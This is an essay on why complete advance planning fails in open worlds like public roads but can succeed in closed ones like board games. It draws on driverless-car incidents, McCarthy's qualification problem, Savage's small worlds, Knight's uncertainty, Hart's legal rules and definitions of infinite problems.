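# Why Open-Ended Problems Resist Complete Planning and Finite Ones Do Not

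## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Planning means deciding beforehand what to do if some situation arises. A common claim in philosophy and engineering is that no finite set of plans can cover everything that may go wrong in an open setting such as a public road, while a bounded problem such as a board game can be planned for completely with enough work. This has become a practical problem for the makers of driverless cars, because someone has to decide in advance how the software will respond on roads where almost anything may happen.

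Suppose one such car comes up behind a broken-down bus that blocks its lane. The engineers foresaw blocked lanes and planned for the car to go round if the other side of the road is free. The other side is free of traffic, but it is under water. So the engineers add an exception that makes the car wait when the way round is flooded. The waiting car then blocks an ambulance on its way to the bus. The engineers add another rule that makes the car pull onto the verge to let an ambulance past, but the passengers from the bus are standing there. Each rule is sensible and works until something turns up that the engineers left out.

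Something close to the first step happened in San Antonio on 20 April 2026. An empty robotaxi from Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, reached a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, the car detected water that it might be unable to cross, slowed down and drove on. The flood swept it away, as The Washington Times (2026) reported, and nobody was hurt. The car had detected the hazard but lacked an adequate response to it.

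### The argument step by step

A *plan* is a rule, fixed in advance, for what to do in a described situation. A *complete plan* is a plan, or a set of plans, with an adequate response to every situation that can arise. Without the word "adequate", "never move" would count as a complete plan for driving, since it is a response to every situation on the road.

Whether a complete plan is possible seems to depend on the setting. In a *closed world*, the planner can list all the relevant objects, states and moves beforehand. Noughts and crosses is a closed world because it has only nine squares and two marks. In an *open world*, something relevant can turn up that is not on the list. *Where driverless cars still have some catching up to do*, from Fraunhofer, the German research institute for cognitive systems, applies the term to everyday traffic, where some scenarios will still overwhelm the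 car however many the developers have thought of. Its examples include an object in the road that may be an empty plastic bag or a heavy package, and a person in fancy dress whom the car does not recognise as a person.

The argument against complete plans in an open world then runs as follows.

1. The plans are finite in number.
2. The obstacles that may arise are not.
3. Each plan handles only some of the obstacles.
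4. So some obstacle always remains for which there is no plan.

The dispute is over premise 3. Premise 1 is hard to deny, since engineers have finite time and a car's computer has finite memory. Premise 2 sounds right for roads, though that depends largely on what counts as a different obstacle.

Premise 3, as stated, is too weak to support the conclusion. Suppose a car has one plan for obstacles that can move by themselves and another for obstacles that cannot. Each plan handles only some obstacles, but together they handle all of them. The conclusion does follow if "some" means "finitely many". If *k* plans handle *n*₁, *n*₂, … , *n*ₖ obstacles, then together they handle at most *n*₁ + *n*₂ + … + *n*ₖ. That number is finite, so if there are infinitely many obstacles, infinitely many remain unhandled. But there is little reason to believe this stronger premise, because one plan may handle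 infinitely many obstacles, as "do not drive into anything solid" does.

The bus and the flood suggest a different repair, that every rule has exceptions. This is more plausible but not enough, because a second rule may cover exactly the cases where the first fails. To reach the conclusion, a defender of the claim has to show that no finite set of rules can cover every case. Three difficulties on one flooded road make that easy to believe, but they do not prove it.

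### How the industry puts it

People who build driverless cars now state the conclusion openly. They call a rare or odd situation an "edge case". In February 2026 Ed Olson, chief executive of the driverless-vehicle company May Mobility, gave Tech Brew, a technology news site, the example of someone walking down the street carrying a disco ball. No sensible engineer would list that as a road hazard. Olson thinks general-purpose vision software copes fairly well with strange sights like this, but that situations that depend on human behaviour are harder.

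Olson objects to the whole method of collecting cases, which he compared to Pokémon, the game in which players try to catch one of every creature. Companies that use this method hope that once they have seen every edge case, nothing that happens next will be new to them. Olson says this works badly because the *long tail* is too long. The long tail is the many kinds of event that are each rare but together common enough to matter. Collecting is also wasteful. Laura Major, chief executive of the robotaxi company Motional, said in January 2026 that less than 1% of the driving data from its fleet is helpful.

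Olson has a commercial interest in this claim, since his company hopes to supply driving technology to others and he favours software that reasons over software that memorises. But critics of the industry agree with him on this point. The safety engineer Phil Koopman writes in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that there are "for practical purposes" an infinite number of edge cases, and that companies learned this after spending tens of billions of dollars. Waymo also concedes in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that "it's impossible to find every edge case on the road". In August, Emmy Martin reported in The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) that the company's cars keep meeting situations "they have no script to handle" as it expands to at least 15 US cities.

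Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, accepts that nobody can collect every scenario but rejects the pessimistic conclusion. In a January 2026 speech, transcribed in Rev's *NVIDIA at CES 2026* (2026), Huang argued that almost any rare scenario breaks down into smaller, ordinary ones. A car that can handle the ordinary ones and reason about how they fit together would then be ready for scenarios it has never encountered. This directly challenges the strong reading of premise 3, because a limited set of familiar scenarios would be enough to prepare for an unlimited number of new ones.

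Koopman gives an example that partly counts against Huang. A pedestrian, a pole and a stop sign are all familiar pieces, but the right behaviour depends on how they relate. If the pole is fixed in the ground and a person is resting a hand on it, the car should stop, let the person cross and go. If the person is holding up a loose pole, this is probably a construction worker, and the car should wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". A system that reasons well enough about these relations could still get both cases right, so the example doesn't refute Huang. But the system needs more than knowledge of the pieces, and how much more is an open question. Huang is cautious too, and Nvidia runs a second, simpler set of driving software underneath the new one because "nobody knows until you drive it forever" that the new one is perfectly safe.

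Koopman also separates two questions that people tend to confuse when they use the word "complete". The first is whether engineers can catch every edge case, and he thinks they cannot. The second, which is the one that matters for safety, is whether they can catch enough edge cases that people will accept the remaining risk. He answers "perhaps", and says this is easily a decade away. Someone can therefore accept the argument above and still consider a driverless taxi safe enough to ride in.

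### Infinite, too many, and never thought of

Speakers in the industry say "infinite" rather loosely, for three situations that call for different remedies.

Sometimes there really are infinitely many cases. The gap between a car and the bus ahead can take any value in a continuous range, so there are infinitely many possible gaps. Chess would have infinitely many possible games if it had no rules to end drawn ones, since two players could move their knights back and forth for as long as they liked. Having infinitely many cases often doesn't prevent planning, because one rule can cover them all. For example, a driver who stays two seconds behind the vehicle in front doesn't need a separate plan for each gap.

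In other situations, the number of cases is finite, but there are too many to list. If a road junction is described by fifty yes-or-no features, such as whether it is raining, whether a school bus is present and whether the traffic lights work, there are 2⁵⁰ combinations, a little over a quadrillion. An engineer who spent one second on each would need about 36 million years. Much of what Koopman has in mind is new combinations of ordinary things like these. Chess also has too many legal positions to list, a number with about 45 digits. But every case is built from known parts, and a good enough rule or search may deal with them without a list.

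There are also cases that nobody has thought of. Koopman once slowed down while driving because something looked odd about a person at the side of the road and a dog in the middle of it. The dog was on its hind legs, straining against a thin cable leash that he could not see. If he had driven between them, he would have caught the leash and dragged the dog. Chess has such cases too, in how games are conducted if not in the positions on the board. FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, admits in the preface to its Laws of Chess that they "cannot cover all possible situations that may arise during a game". Arbiters are to decide the rest by analogy with situations the Laws do regulate, and FIDE warns that too detailed a rule might get in the way of a fair decision.

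An *unknown unknown* is a possibility that the planner has not thought of and so has given no probability. Even in a domain with only twelve possible mishaps, one that the planner has missed can defeat the plan. But a plan may cope with an unforeseen case by luck or by being general, as "slow down when something looks odd" did for Koopman. The San Antonio flood does not seem to have been an unknown unknown. Waymo described the restrictions it brought in that day as additional, which suggests that it had already thought about floods but had not planned well enough for them.

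### Living with an incomplete list

Engineers who accept that their list has gaps can limit the conditions in which the car has to drive. The *operational design domain* of an automated vehicle is the set of conditions in which its makers designed it to work. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), the British standards body's entry for the term, mentions limits on place, weather, time of day, and the kind of road or traffic. Waymo first responded to the flood by adding such limits. Within the day it had used weather controls and map changes to keep its 3,791 affected vehicles away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. When it filed the recall in May, it was still working on the final remedy. In iTeh Standards' *Road Vehicles*, the international specification for describing such domains, only a "level 5" car, one that can drive itself everywhere, has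 an unlimited domain.

A smaller domain has fewer hazards, but it is still not a closed world. For example, a man with a disco ball can walk down a street well inside the domain on a dry afternoon. The car must also notice when it has left its domain. Under safety guidance from the University of York, a manufacturer has to demonstrate that the car can do this and that it then either hands over to a human driver or brings itself to a state of minimum risk.

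That last step is a *fallback*, a general response for when no specific plan fits. Tech Brew's *What we learned during a ride-along in a driverless May Mobility minivan* (2025) describes one used when a garbage truck blocked the minivan's path in a parking lot. A person might have seen that the truck had not yet started emptying the nearby dumpster and driven around the truck. The minivan waited until the truck had finished and moved off. Olson said it may not have done the perfect thing, "but it did a safe thing".

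Waiting is a single rule that applies to an unlimited number of obstacles, so fallbacks are the best practical evidence against the strong reading of premise 3. But a fallback isn't adequate in every situation, and waiting is fine in a parking lot but dangerous in rising water. Many companies therefore use a remote human assistant as the fallback, whom the car contacts when it is uncertain. Koopman regards this as indispensable for now but describes two ways it can fail. The car has to detect that it needs help, and machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in the situations they have had too little training for. The assistant may then need tens of seconds to understand the scene, which keeps changing in the meantime.

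The remaining option is *run-time planning*, which means working out what to do when the situation arises instead of beforehand. Olson's model for it is a newly licensed 16-year-old driver, who has seen very little but can still reason through something unfamiliar. It seems clearer not to call the software for this a plan, because it contains a method for finding responses and no list of situations. An opponent of the claim could still call it one very general plan, since it is finite and engineers fix it in advance. If run-time planning became good enough, plans for open worlds would still never be complete, but that would matter much less.

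### What could count as evidence

Philosophers can use argument to examine whether a list of possible mishaps is ever complete. The usual starting point is the computer scientist John McCarthy's puzzle about a rowboat, which can fail to cross a river for reasons that nobody finishes listing. The puzzle doesn't show how often an unlisted mishap occurs. A mathematical proof can establish what follows from premises 1 to 3 under exact definitions, but not whether real roads fit those definitions. A completely solved game shows that complete plans exist in some closed worlds, including large ones.

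The evidence for open worlds is statistical and messier. Under certain assumptions, researchers can estimate the total probability of kinds of event that nobody has yet observed, but not what those events are. A fleet's safety record combines the harm from situations that were planned for and those that were not. It is the natural evidence for the standard in the United Nations rules of June 2026, which, according to UN News (2026), require automated driving to match or exceed a competent human driver. A fleet could meet that standard even if its plans left out many situations, as long as those situations were rare or the fallbacks were good. Individual failures show that the plans missed particular situations, but they are a poor guide to how many were missed, because the news covers embarrassing failures and few near misses.

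Controlled tests avoid some of these problems by deliberately putting a machine in a rare situation. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) explains that ordinary driving on public roads is necessary but does not effectively cover rare, complex incidents, so testers build short scenarios around the situations most likely to expose a defect. Waymo does much the same in simulation, where the surrounding traffic reacts to its car. Such tests can show more clearly than a safety record or a list of failures whether a system copes with something new to it. But a person, or a program that a person wrote, has to come up with each scenario, so the tests are limited to situations that their designers can imagine or their program can generate.

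## Why the list of things that can go wrong never closes

John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research, came to the rowboat puzzle because he wanted machines that act on proof. *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy and Hayes, 1969) describes a program that stores its knowledge of the world as sentences in formal logic. The program looks for a strategy that it can prove will achieve its goal, then carries it out. The paper also describes a simpler "Missouri program", with the motto "Show me", which leaves the search to a person and only checks the steps of the proof before acting.

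Suppose the goal is to cross a river, and there is a rowboat on the bank. To prove that its plan will work, a program needs a general premise, such as "anyone with a rowboat can cross a river". This premise is false. David Chapman, in the online book *Meaningness*, points out that the oars may be missing, the boat may have a hole in it or be locked to the dock, the rower may have a broken arm, and the river may lead to a waterfall or be full of hippos. A programmer can write each exception into the premise, but then the program has to rule out every one of them before it can move. The premise still isn't true, because however many conditions the programmer adds, "anyone will still be able to think of additional requirements not yet stated" (McCarthy, 1980). McCarthy had already raised this difficulty in *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence* (1977). He called it the *qualification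 problem* because each condition qualifies the general rule.

The other standard example is a potato in a car's tailpipe, which stops the engine from starting. Nobody looks for one before turning the key. Thielscher, in *The Qualification Problem*, gives two reasons why looking wouldn't solve the problem: there are many other possible obstacles, and someone could block the pipe after the driver has checked it, while the driver is walking round to the front door. Because of the second reason, even a driver with a complete list of obstacles to check couldn't be certain that the car would start.

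McCarthy's point applies to lists of specific conditions. The single entry "nothing prevents the crossing" would complete the list, but it would be useless because a planner could check it only by going through the specific obstacles or trying to cross. Apparently, then, a planner cannot have a complete list of conditions that can be checked beforehand.

### Assuming that nothing is wrong

McCarthy's reply was a method called *circumscription*, in which a program assumes that nothing is abnormal unless it has reason to think so.

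1. The programmer writes the rule with one general exception: a person with a rowboat can cross the river unless something about the boat is abnormal.
2. The programmer adds the known faults as separate sentences. A boat with a hole is abnormal, and so is a boat without oars. Nothing in the program implies that these are the only faults.
3. The program takes in the facts of the case. There is a river, and there is a boat on the bank.
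4. Two states of affairs fit these facts, one in which the boat is normal and one in which it is abnormal. The program discards the abnormal one, because the facts do not require it.
5. In what remains the boat is normal, so the program concludes that the person can cross.

If someone then tells the program that the oars are missing, only the abnormal boat fits the facts, and the program withdraws its conclusion. Logicians call this kind of reasoning *nonmonotonic* because adding premises can remove a conclusion, which never happens in ordinary logic. More exactly, the program keeps a state of affairs *M* that fits the facts if no other state that fits them has abnormalities that are a proper subset of those in *M*. It then concludes whatever is true in every state it has kept.

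With this method the program can act without first checking for hippos. A programmer who learns of a new fault, such as Chapman's boat full of electric eels, only has to add one sentence and can leave the rule unchanged. Thielscher regards a general exception of this sort as the only solution, because it is usually impossible to list every reason for failure in advance.

But the method does not guarantee a correct answer. If the boat contains eels that the program has not detected, the program wrongly concludes that the person can cross. In this simple form, it also ignores how likely a fault is. Unless someone has written a sentence about rotting boats, the program assumes that a rotting boat has no hole as readily as it assumes this of a new one. One short clause covers an unlimited number of exceptions, but it is not a complete plan, because it only marks the cases in which the rule fails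 and contains no response to any of them.

The simple form had another defect, which the computer scientist Vladimir Lifschitz found in 1987. Suppose an agent blocks a car's exhaust and then tries to start the engine. The sensible prediction is that the blocking works and the engine doesn't start, which makes the engine abnormal. In another story, the blocking mysteriously fails and the engine starts, so the blocking is abnormal and the engine is not. Each story contains one abnormality, and neither set of abnormalities is a subset of the other, so the program keeps both stories and can't predict that the car won't start. Thielscher's repair is to prefer stories in which every abnormality has a cause. A blocked exhaust causes the engine to fail, but nothing in the other story causes the blocking to fail, so the repair restores the sensible prediction. Thielscher has used the repaired method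 to control robots, but the unseen eels are as much of a problem as before.

### Small worlds

A planner could also use probabilities instead of proof. In *Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954), the statistician Leonard Savage sets out a decision as a table. In his example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. The rows are the cook's possible acts, which are to break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. The columns are the possible states of the world, in which the egg is good or rotten. Each cell holds the consequence of an act in a given state, such as a six-egg omelette or five good eggs destroyed.

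Savage then considers what this table leaves out. The cook may not know whether one rotten egg spoils a six-egg omelette. Savage says there are then four states, because the egg may be good or rotten, and a rotten egg may or may not spoil the omelette. A spoiled omelette would also lead to further decisions, so "break into bowl" has to become several acts, one of which is "break into bowl, and in case of disaster have toast". Savage always handles an omission by adding a row or a column, much as a programmer adds conditions to the rule about rowboats.

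Savage sums up planning everything in advance with the proverb "Look before you leap", and contrasts it with "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". Taken to the limit, the first proverb means choosing one policy for the rest of one's life, in every detail, before doing anything. Savage calls this "utterly ridiculous" because nobody could do it. He adds that we can't even plan a picnic or play a game of chess this way.

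Complete planning is beyond us in chess because the list of states is too long to go through, and for a picnic because nobody has the list. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, writes that a game counts as a small world in Savage's sense "almost by definition", which seems inconsistent with Savage's own remark about chess. Binmore seems to use "small world" for a problem whose states are all known, and Savage for one whose states a person can actually examine in full.

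Savage reconciles the proverbs by confining attention to a *small world*, a simplified problem in which the planner can look before leaping. Crossing a bridge when one comes to it means doing this for one small world after another. He admits that he can't formulate criteria for choosing small worlds, and thinks the choice may be a matter of judgement and experience. He also shows that a small world can hide uncertainty. In his example, a man called Jones is choosing between a sedan, a convertible and keeping his thousand dollars. Each looks like a definite outcome but is another gamble. The convertible is worth having only if Jones gets his long holiday somewhere warm, and neither car is worth having if someone in his family is about to fall ill.

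According to Binmore, Savage confined the theory in this way because his axioms require only that a person's choices be consistent with each other, not that the person's probabilities be accurate. Savage himself gave inconsistent answers to a puzzle about gambles that the economist Maurice Allais put to him, and revised them when someone pointed this out. A person who did the same for every piece of news that might ever arrive would end up with a consistent set of probabilities worth trusting more than the original gut feelings, but only someone who had already thought of all the possible news could do this. Binmore compares the theory to Euclid's geometry, whose rule that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees is very nearly true of a triangle drawn in a field but false of one drawn across a large part of the globe.

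Savage's son Sam argues in *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020) that critics make too much of this. He says that someone who wants to build an airliner will learn more from a paper aeroplane than from a model in plastic blocks, because the paper one flies. He adds that an accountant has to know that 1 + 1 = 2, but needs more than that, and a good one also watches for fraud. This is a fair defence of small models as a way to learn, but it doesn't resolve the question of completeness, because the accountant's arithmetic doesn't include a list of possible frauds.

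### A decision with a column missing

In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson use an example based on Australian history. A conservationist wants to get rid of the prickly pear, an invasive cactus. She can release a moth that may eat it, or go on uprooting it by hand. She considers two states of the world, one in which the moth eats the cactus and one in which it does not. She has left out the possibility that the moth becomes a pest itself and eats native plants instead.

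The table below adds made-up values and probabilities. The conservationist considers only two outcomes, the one in the first column, at 60%, and the moth failing to eat the cactus, at 40%. The table splits the second outcome into the case she had in mind and the case she missed.

| | Moth eats the cactus (60%) | Moth ignores the cactus and does no harm (20%) | Moth ignores the cactus and eats native plants (20%) |
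|---|---|---|---|
| **Release the moth** | cactus gone: +10 | effort wasted: −2 | native plants lost: −50 |
| **Uproot by hand** | cactus thrives: 0 | cactus thrives: 0 | cactus thrives: 0 |

By her own figures, releasing the moth is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−2) = 5.2 on average and uprooting by hand is worth 0, so she releases it. Including the missing case lowers the value of release to 0.6 × 10 + 0.2 × (−2) + 0.2 × (−50) = −4.4, so she should carry on uprooting. Uprooting is the better choice whenever the chance of the missing case is above about 11%.

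Her original columns covered every possibility, since the moth either eats the cactus or doesn't. But she got the consequence in one cell wrong, because she treated every way of not eating the cactus as harmless. It is therefore easy to list states that cover everything, but hard to divide them finely enough that each one has a single consequence, because to do that the planner has to think of the native plants.

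A plan with a gap in it may still work perfectly. The moth released in Australia in the 1920s eradicated the cactus, though other pest controls introduced there had worse results.

### Knight, Friedman and events without odds

The table needed a probability for each column, and the economist Frank Knight doubted that people can always supply one. *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (Knight, 1921) uses *risk* for cases where people know, from calculation or past records, how outcomes are distributed over a group of similar instances. It uses *uncertainty* for cases where nobody can form such a group because the situation is "in a high degree unique". An insurer can deal with risk by pooling thousands of policies, since the total loss is fairly predictable even though no single fire is. Knight also wrote that a business doesn't need to foresee particular events if it knows every possible outcome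 and its probability. This condition is demanding because it requires a complete list of outcomes.

Milton Friedman, who had worked with Savage, rejected the distinction between risk and uncertainty. The economist John Kay's *Radical Uncertainty* quotes him as holding that we may treat people "as if they assigned numerical probabilities to every conceivable event". The argument for this comes from the philosopher Frank Ramsey and the statistician Bruno de Finetti. If someone's choices among bets do not fit any consistent set of probabilities, a bookmaker can offer that person a series of bets that each look attractive but together guarantee a loss. Sensible people therefore behave as if they had probabilities, even when they have no records to base them on. *De Finetti on Uncertainty* explains that this view makes risk and uncertainty indistinguishable.

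Kay replies that sensible people can decline to bet, and mostly do. He thinks the usual rational response to uncertainty is to say "I don't know". He gives the example of Covid-19, before which experts widely expected a pandemic of some kind. Kay and his co-author Mervyn King had themselves predicted an epidemic from a new virus, in a book published as the Covid-19 pandemic began. Yet Kay considers it senseless to ask what the probability was that one would break out in Wuhan in December 2019.

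Friedman is right in one respect. A car that comes to a flooded road has to bet, because it must stop, turn round or drive on, and each choice is reasonable only on some view of how deep the water is. Knight nearly conceded this when he wrote that, in a single instance, the difference between a measurable risk and an unmeasurable uncertainty makes "no difference for conduct". The economists LeRoy and Singell later argued from his work that he never denied that people act on subjective probabilities. But Friedman's claim covers every *conceivable* event, and in practice a planner can give a probability only to events that someone has conceived of. The conservationist had no opinion at all about moths that eat native plants. The list of things that can go wrong can therefore have gaps even if Friedman is right that Knight's distinction serves no purpose. Knight mentions such cases almost as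 an afterthought, as occurrences so "unexpected by any one" that they hardly count as errors of judgement. His distinction is still in use, and Joel Lehman and colleagues have recently applied it to machine learning.

### A column for everything else

Economists have found it hard to build unawareness into formal models. *Decision-theoretic approaches to non-knowledge in economics* (2014) describes a 1998 proof by Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini that the standard models, in which the planner starts with the full list of states, cannot represent it. Newer models therefore give the full list to the modeller and only part of it to the planner. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) goes further by modelling an agent who knows that she is unaware of something. She can't correct for this by assigning a little probability to the possibilities she has missed, because she would need to know what they were.

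The obvious remedy is a catch-all, an extra column headed "something else". De Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, gives the example of someone with a wrapped book who thinks it must be a novel or a collection of poems and has never heard of short stories. A catch-all lets this person reserve some probability for short stories without having thought of them. Critics ask how much to reserve, and the philosopher Richard Bradley, whom de Canson quotes, wonders on what basis we could set a probability for prospects we know nothing about. De Canson argues that this is no reason to reject catch-alls, and that standard probability theory can represent growing awareness quite well with them. Statisticians can sometimes estimate this probability from how often surprises have turned up before.

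Other theorists use no catch-all and instead offer a rule for revising probabilities after a new possibility is discovered. Karni and Vierø proposed *reverse Bayesianism*, under which people who become aware of a new possibility keep the relative probabilities of the old ones. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) states the rule as π₁(*E*)/π₁(*F*) = π₀(*E*)/π₀(*F*) for any two old events *E* and *F*, where π₀ stands for the probabilities before the discovery and π₁ for those after it. Someone who thought a novel three times as likely as poems should still think so after hearing of short stories. Steele and Stefánsson reject this as a general rule. It also doesn't settle how much probability the short stories should get, and it can't be applied until somebody has thought of them.

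Even if a planner could assign a probability to unforeseen outcomes, she still wouldn't know how good or bad they would be. Suppose the conservationist adds a "something else" column to her table and gives it 10%. She has no value to enter there for releasing the moth. The column can still count in favour of acts she can undo. She can stop uprooting cactus at any time, but she can't recapture the moths once she has released them. The column can also help her decide when to be careful. Steele and Stefánsson point out that people learn which situations tend to surprise them, even though they can't predict the surprise itself, so "something else" should get a higher probability for a new technology than for making an omelette.

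### No vehicles in the park

Lawyers have the same difficulty with rules. In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that forbids people to take a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly forbids cars, but it is less clear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart said that a rule has a core of settled cases and a "penumbra" of doubtful ones. His critic Lon Fuller asked about a working truck from the Second World War that local patriots want to mount on a pedestal as a memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but the rule was hardly meant to keep out memorials.

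Hart came back to the example in *The Concept of Law* (1961). If the world had only a finite number of features, he wrote, and we knew them all and every way they could combine, lawmakers could provide for everything in advance. He thought they fail to do so because they can't foresee every combination of facts, and also because they have not fully decided what they want. A council that bans vehicles is thinking of peace and quiet, and of cars and buses. It has never considered whether to give up a little of the quiet for the sake of children in an electric toy car. Someone has to make that choice, whether the council foresees toy cars or one appears unexpectedly.

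A complete plan needs an adequate response to every situation, but sometimes nobody has settled what counts as adequate. This difficulty doesn't arise in McCarthy's rowboat example, where everyone agrees on what success is. A driverless minivan waiting behind a garbage truck is safe, but it blocks traffic. How long it should wait before trying to go around depends on how its makers weigh delay against danger, which they can't settle by listing more situations involving trucks.

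The law leaves some decisions until later. It requires people to take due care rather than listing every careless act, and courts decide after the event whether they did. This is flexible, but people know less beforehand about what they may do. Hart did not think that doubtful cases made rules worthless, and most people can tell that a ban on vehicles in a park applies to their car.

### Four ways of coping

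If every general rule has unlisted exceptions, it is a little surprising that planning works as often as it does. Chapman, in Meaningness, identifies three ways people deal with these exceptions.

People may make what Chapman calls a *closed-world idealization*, which means pretending to know all the relevant factors. Savage's omelette is an example. Chapman thinks people may get away with this, and that they can do it badly or well. A cook who ignores the chance of an earthquake is doing it well.

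They may also change the world to bring it closer to the pretence, by making objects more uniform and shielding them from outside influences. Thielscher gives the example of Shakey, an early robot that planned its own actions. It successfully pushed regular blocks about, but in an artificial environment without unexpected disturbances. A fenced railway line does something similar for trains, and it is much easier to write rules for a train than for a car in a city street.

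Planners may also reason as if the list of things that can go wrong were complete, and then check the result against reality. For example, a family that plans to row across a river on Sunday can look at the boat on Saturday.

Chapman's fourth option is to do very little of this reasoning beforehand and deal with the river on arrival. Eels that no sensible person would have thought to list are easy to see from the bank. This seems to me the best practical answer to McCarthy, because only a few of the endless possible faults in a boat will be present in this one today. Chapman makes the more general point that nearly anything might be relevant, but in any specific case nearly everything turns out not to be.

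He also admits that people who deal with trouble only when it comes can get into situations they can't get out of. A rower who learns about a waterfall in midstream has learned too late. He says planning ahead is most valuable where such mistakes are serious or likely. The robotaxi in San Antonio noticed the flood when it got there, but that was not enough. Some trouble can't be seen even on arrival. A driver can't see a potato in the tailpipe from the driver's seat, and Koopman could not see the leash between the man and the dog.

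A middle course is to prepare for trouble without specifying it. Sam Savage's own proverb is that the more options people have in place for crossing bridges, the less they need to look before they leap. Kay recommends two habits from engineering: building a system in modules, so that a part can fail without bringing down the whole, and allowing more margin than seems necessary. A spare oar, for example, is useful whether the first one breaks, floats away or is needed for something else.

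### No guarantee, or frequent failure?

McCarthy observed that for every list of conditions, someone can think of another, so no such list proves that a plan will work. This does not imply that plans for an open world must fail often, though many people conclude that it does.

Suppose that infinitely many obstacles could stop the rowboat, that the most likely has a probability of 1 in 100, and that each of the others is half as likely as the one before. The probabilities 1/100, 1/200, 1/400 and so on add up to 1/50. The chance that at least one obstacle occurs can't be more than that sum, so the boat gets across at least 98% of the time, although nobody could finish the list. Suppose instead that the probabilities are 1/100, 1/200, 1/300, 1/400 and so on. They still shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit, and if the obstacles arise independently of one another, the boat is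 certain to meet one. McCarthy's observation is true in both cases. We can tell that real rivers are more like the first case because rowboats usually get across, which nobody could have worked out from the argument.

The missing guarantee still matters in practice. A failure that happens once in a million trips hardly matters to a person with one boat, but a fleet that makes a million independent trips has about a 63% chance of at least one such failure. As in the moth example, an omission can also be serious enough to reverse a decision even when it is less likely than the cases on the list.

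A fallback doesn't restore the guarantee either. Going home instead of crossing the river is also an action, as is stopping a car, and each depends on conditions that nobody can finish listing. Stopping a car, for example, requires working brakes and a safe place to stop. If a plan and its fallback each fail once in a hundred times, and for unrelated reasons, they fail together only once in ten thousand. But the reasons are often related, as when rising water makes it dangerous for a car either to keep going or to stop.

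## What makes a problem finite or infinite

Whether a problem can be nearly finished depends on how much the remaining items matter, not on how many there are. A rowboat, for example, may face infinitely many possible obstacles and still get across 98% of the time. *An Advent of Thought* (Kaarel, 2025), a set of notes on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, contains the fullest recent attempt to define finite and infinite problems. The notes are mainly about whether anyone could finish understanding how thinking works, but the definitions apply to any kind of work.

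A *finite problem* is one that a finite amount of work can settle, or come close to settling. Kaarel's examples include proving or disproving a typical conjecture in mathematics, building a particular kind of house, and coming up with special relativity. A finite problem can still be extremely hard. In a comment on the notes, a reader called Ishual includes proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers.

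An *infinite problem* is one in which the important work left to do always exceeds the important work already done. Kaarel's examples are mathematics as a whole, inventing all useful technologies, writing novels, being funny, and cooking mushroom pies. The last presumably refers to the art of cooking the pies, in which there is always something better to try, since making a single pie is a task that can be finished.

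### Pressing a button for ever

Kaarel begins by calling a problem infinite if, however much progress people have made, they have even more left to make.

A counterexample to this definition is a person locked in a room that contains only a button. They earn one unit of good each day they press it, and they can't make an art of pressing it or find a better way to do it. After pressing it every day for a thousand days, they have earned a thousand units and could still earn many thousands more, so judged by the amount left, pressing the button is an infinite problem. Kaarel thinks this is the wrong answer because the person has nothing to work out.

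The next definition is therefore based on novelty. A problem is infinite if what remains new and challenging in it always exceeds what people have already met. The button has a little novelty on the first morning and hardly any afterwards, so it is finite under this definition. Kaarel is still "sort of unhappy" with this, and it leaves open how to measure novelty.

Under the last definition, a problem is infinite if no finite protocol, meaning a fixed set of instructions, deals with it satisfactorily. This avoids having to measure novelty. The button is a finite problem because "Press the button every morning" is such a protocol. Kaarel reaches this definition by looking for problems that nobody can finish at any level, whether the level is doing the work, working out how to do it, or working out how to work that out. Ruling out a protocol is enough to rule out finishing at every level, because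 finished work would itself serve as a protocol and an answer to any of the higher-level questions would provide one.

A protocol in this sense is much like a set of plans, and "satisfactory" has the same role as "adequate" has for a complete plan. But Kaarel counts a problem as infinite only if every protocol falls short of any fixed share of what matters, however small. If one protocol reliably achieved a tenth of what matters, the problem would be finite, even if nobody could ever plan for all of it.

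### Measuring what is new

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) defines a system as open-ended for an observer if its output stays both novel and learnable. A television that keeps changing channel is novel but not learnable, because the channels so far don't help the viewer predict the next one. In *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026), Zhu and Van Roy object that a system can meet this definition without ever getting better at anything.

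They propose to measure novelty by how much an agent has to know. In their setting, an agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives a reward, without knowing beforehand which actions pay well. The *bit-equivalent* of an average reward ρ is the least information about the environment that an agent needs in order to earn it:

*B*(ρ) = the smallest possible *I*(θ; *A*) among ways of choosing *A* that earn at least ρ on average.

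Here θ stands for the unknown facts, *A* for the chosen action, and *I*(θ; *A*) for the information the two share. An environment is open-ended if some agent can earn rewards whose average bit-equivalent over the rounds so far grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

The button fails this test because one bit of information is always enough to choose between its two options, pressing and not pressing. A problem with infinitely many options can fail it too. Zhu and Van Roy consider an endless row of slot machines whose average payouts are independent of one another. An agent can try at most *T* machines in *T* rounds, and picking out one of them takes only log₂ *T* bits of information, which is about 20 bits for a million rounds.

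The paper's example of an open-ended environment is an endless row of switches. Each switch adds a fixed but unknown amount to the reward when it is on. These amounts average −1, with a standard deviation of 1, so only about one switch in six is worth turning on. An agent that knew a switch's value exactly would gain about 0.083 from it on average. It would therefore have to know the values of about 12 switches to earn a reward of 1 and about 24 to earn 2, and any further improvement would always take new information.

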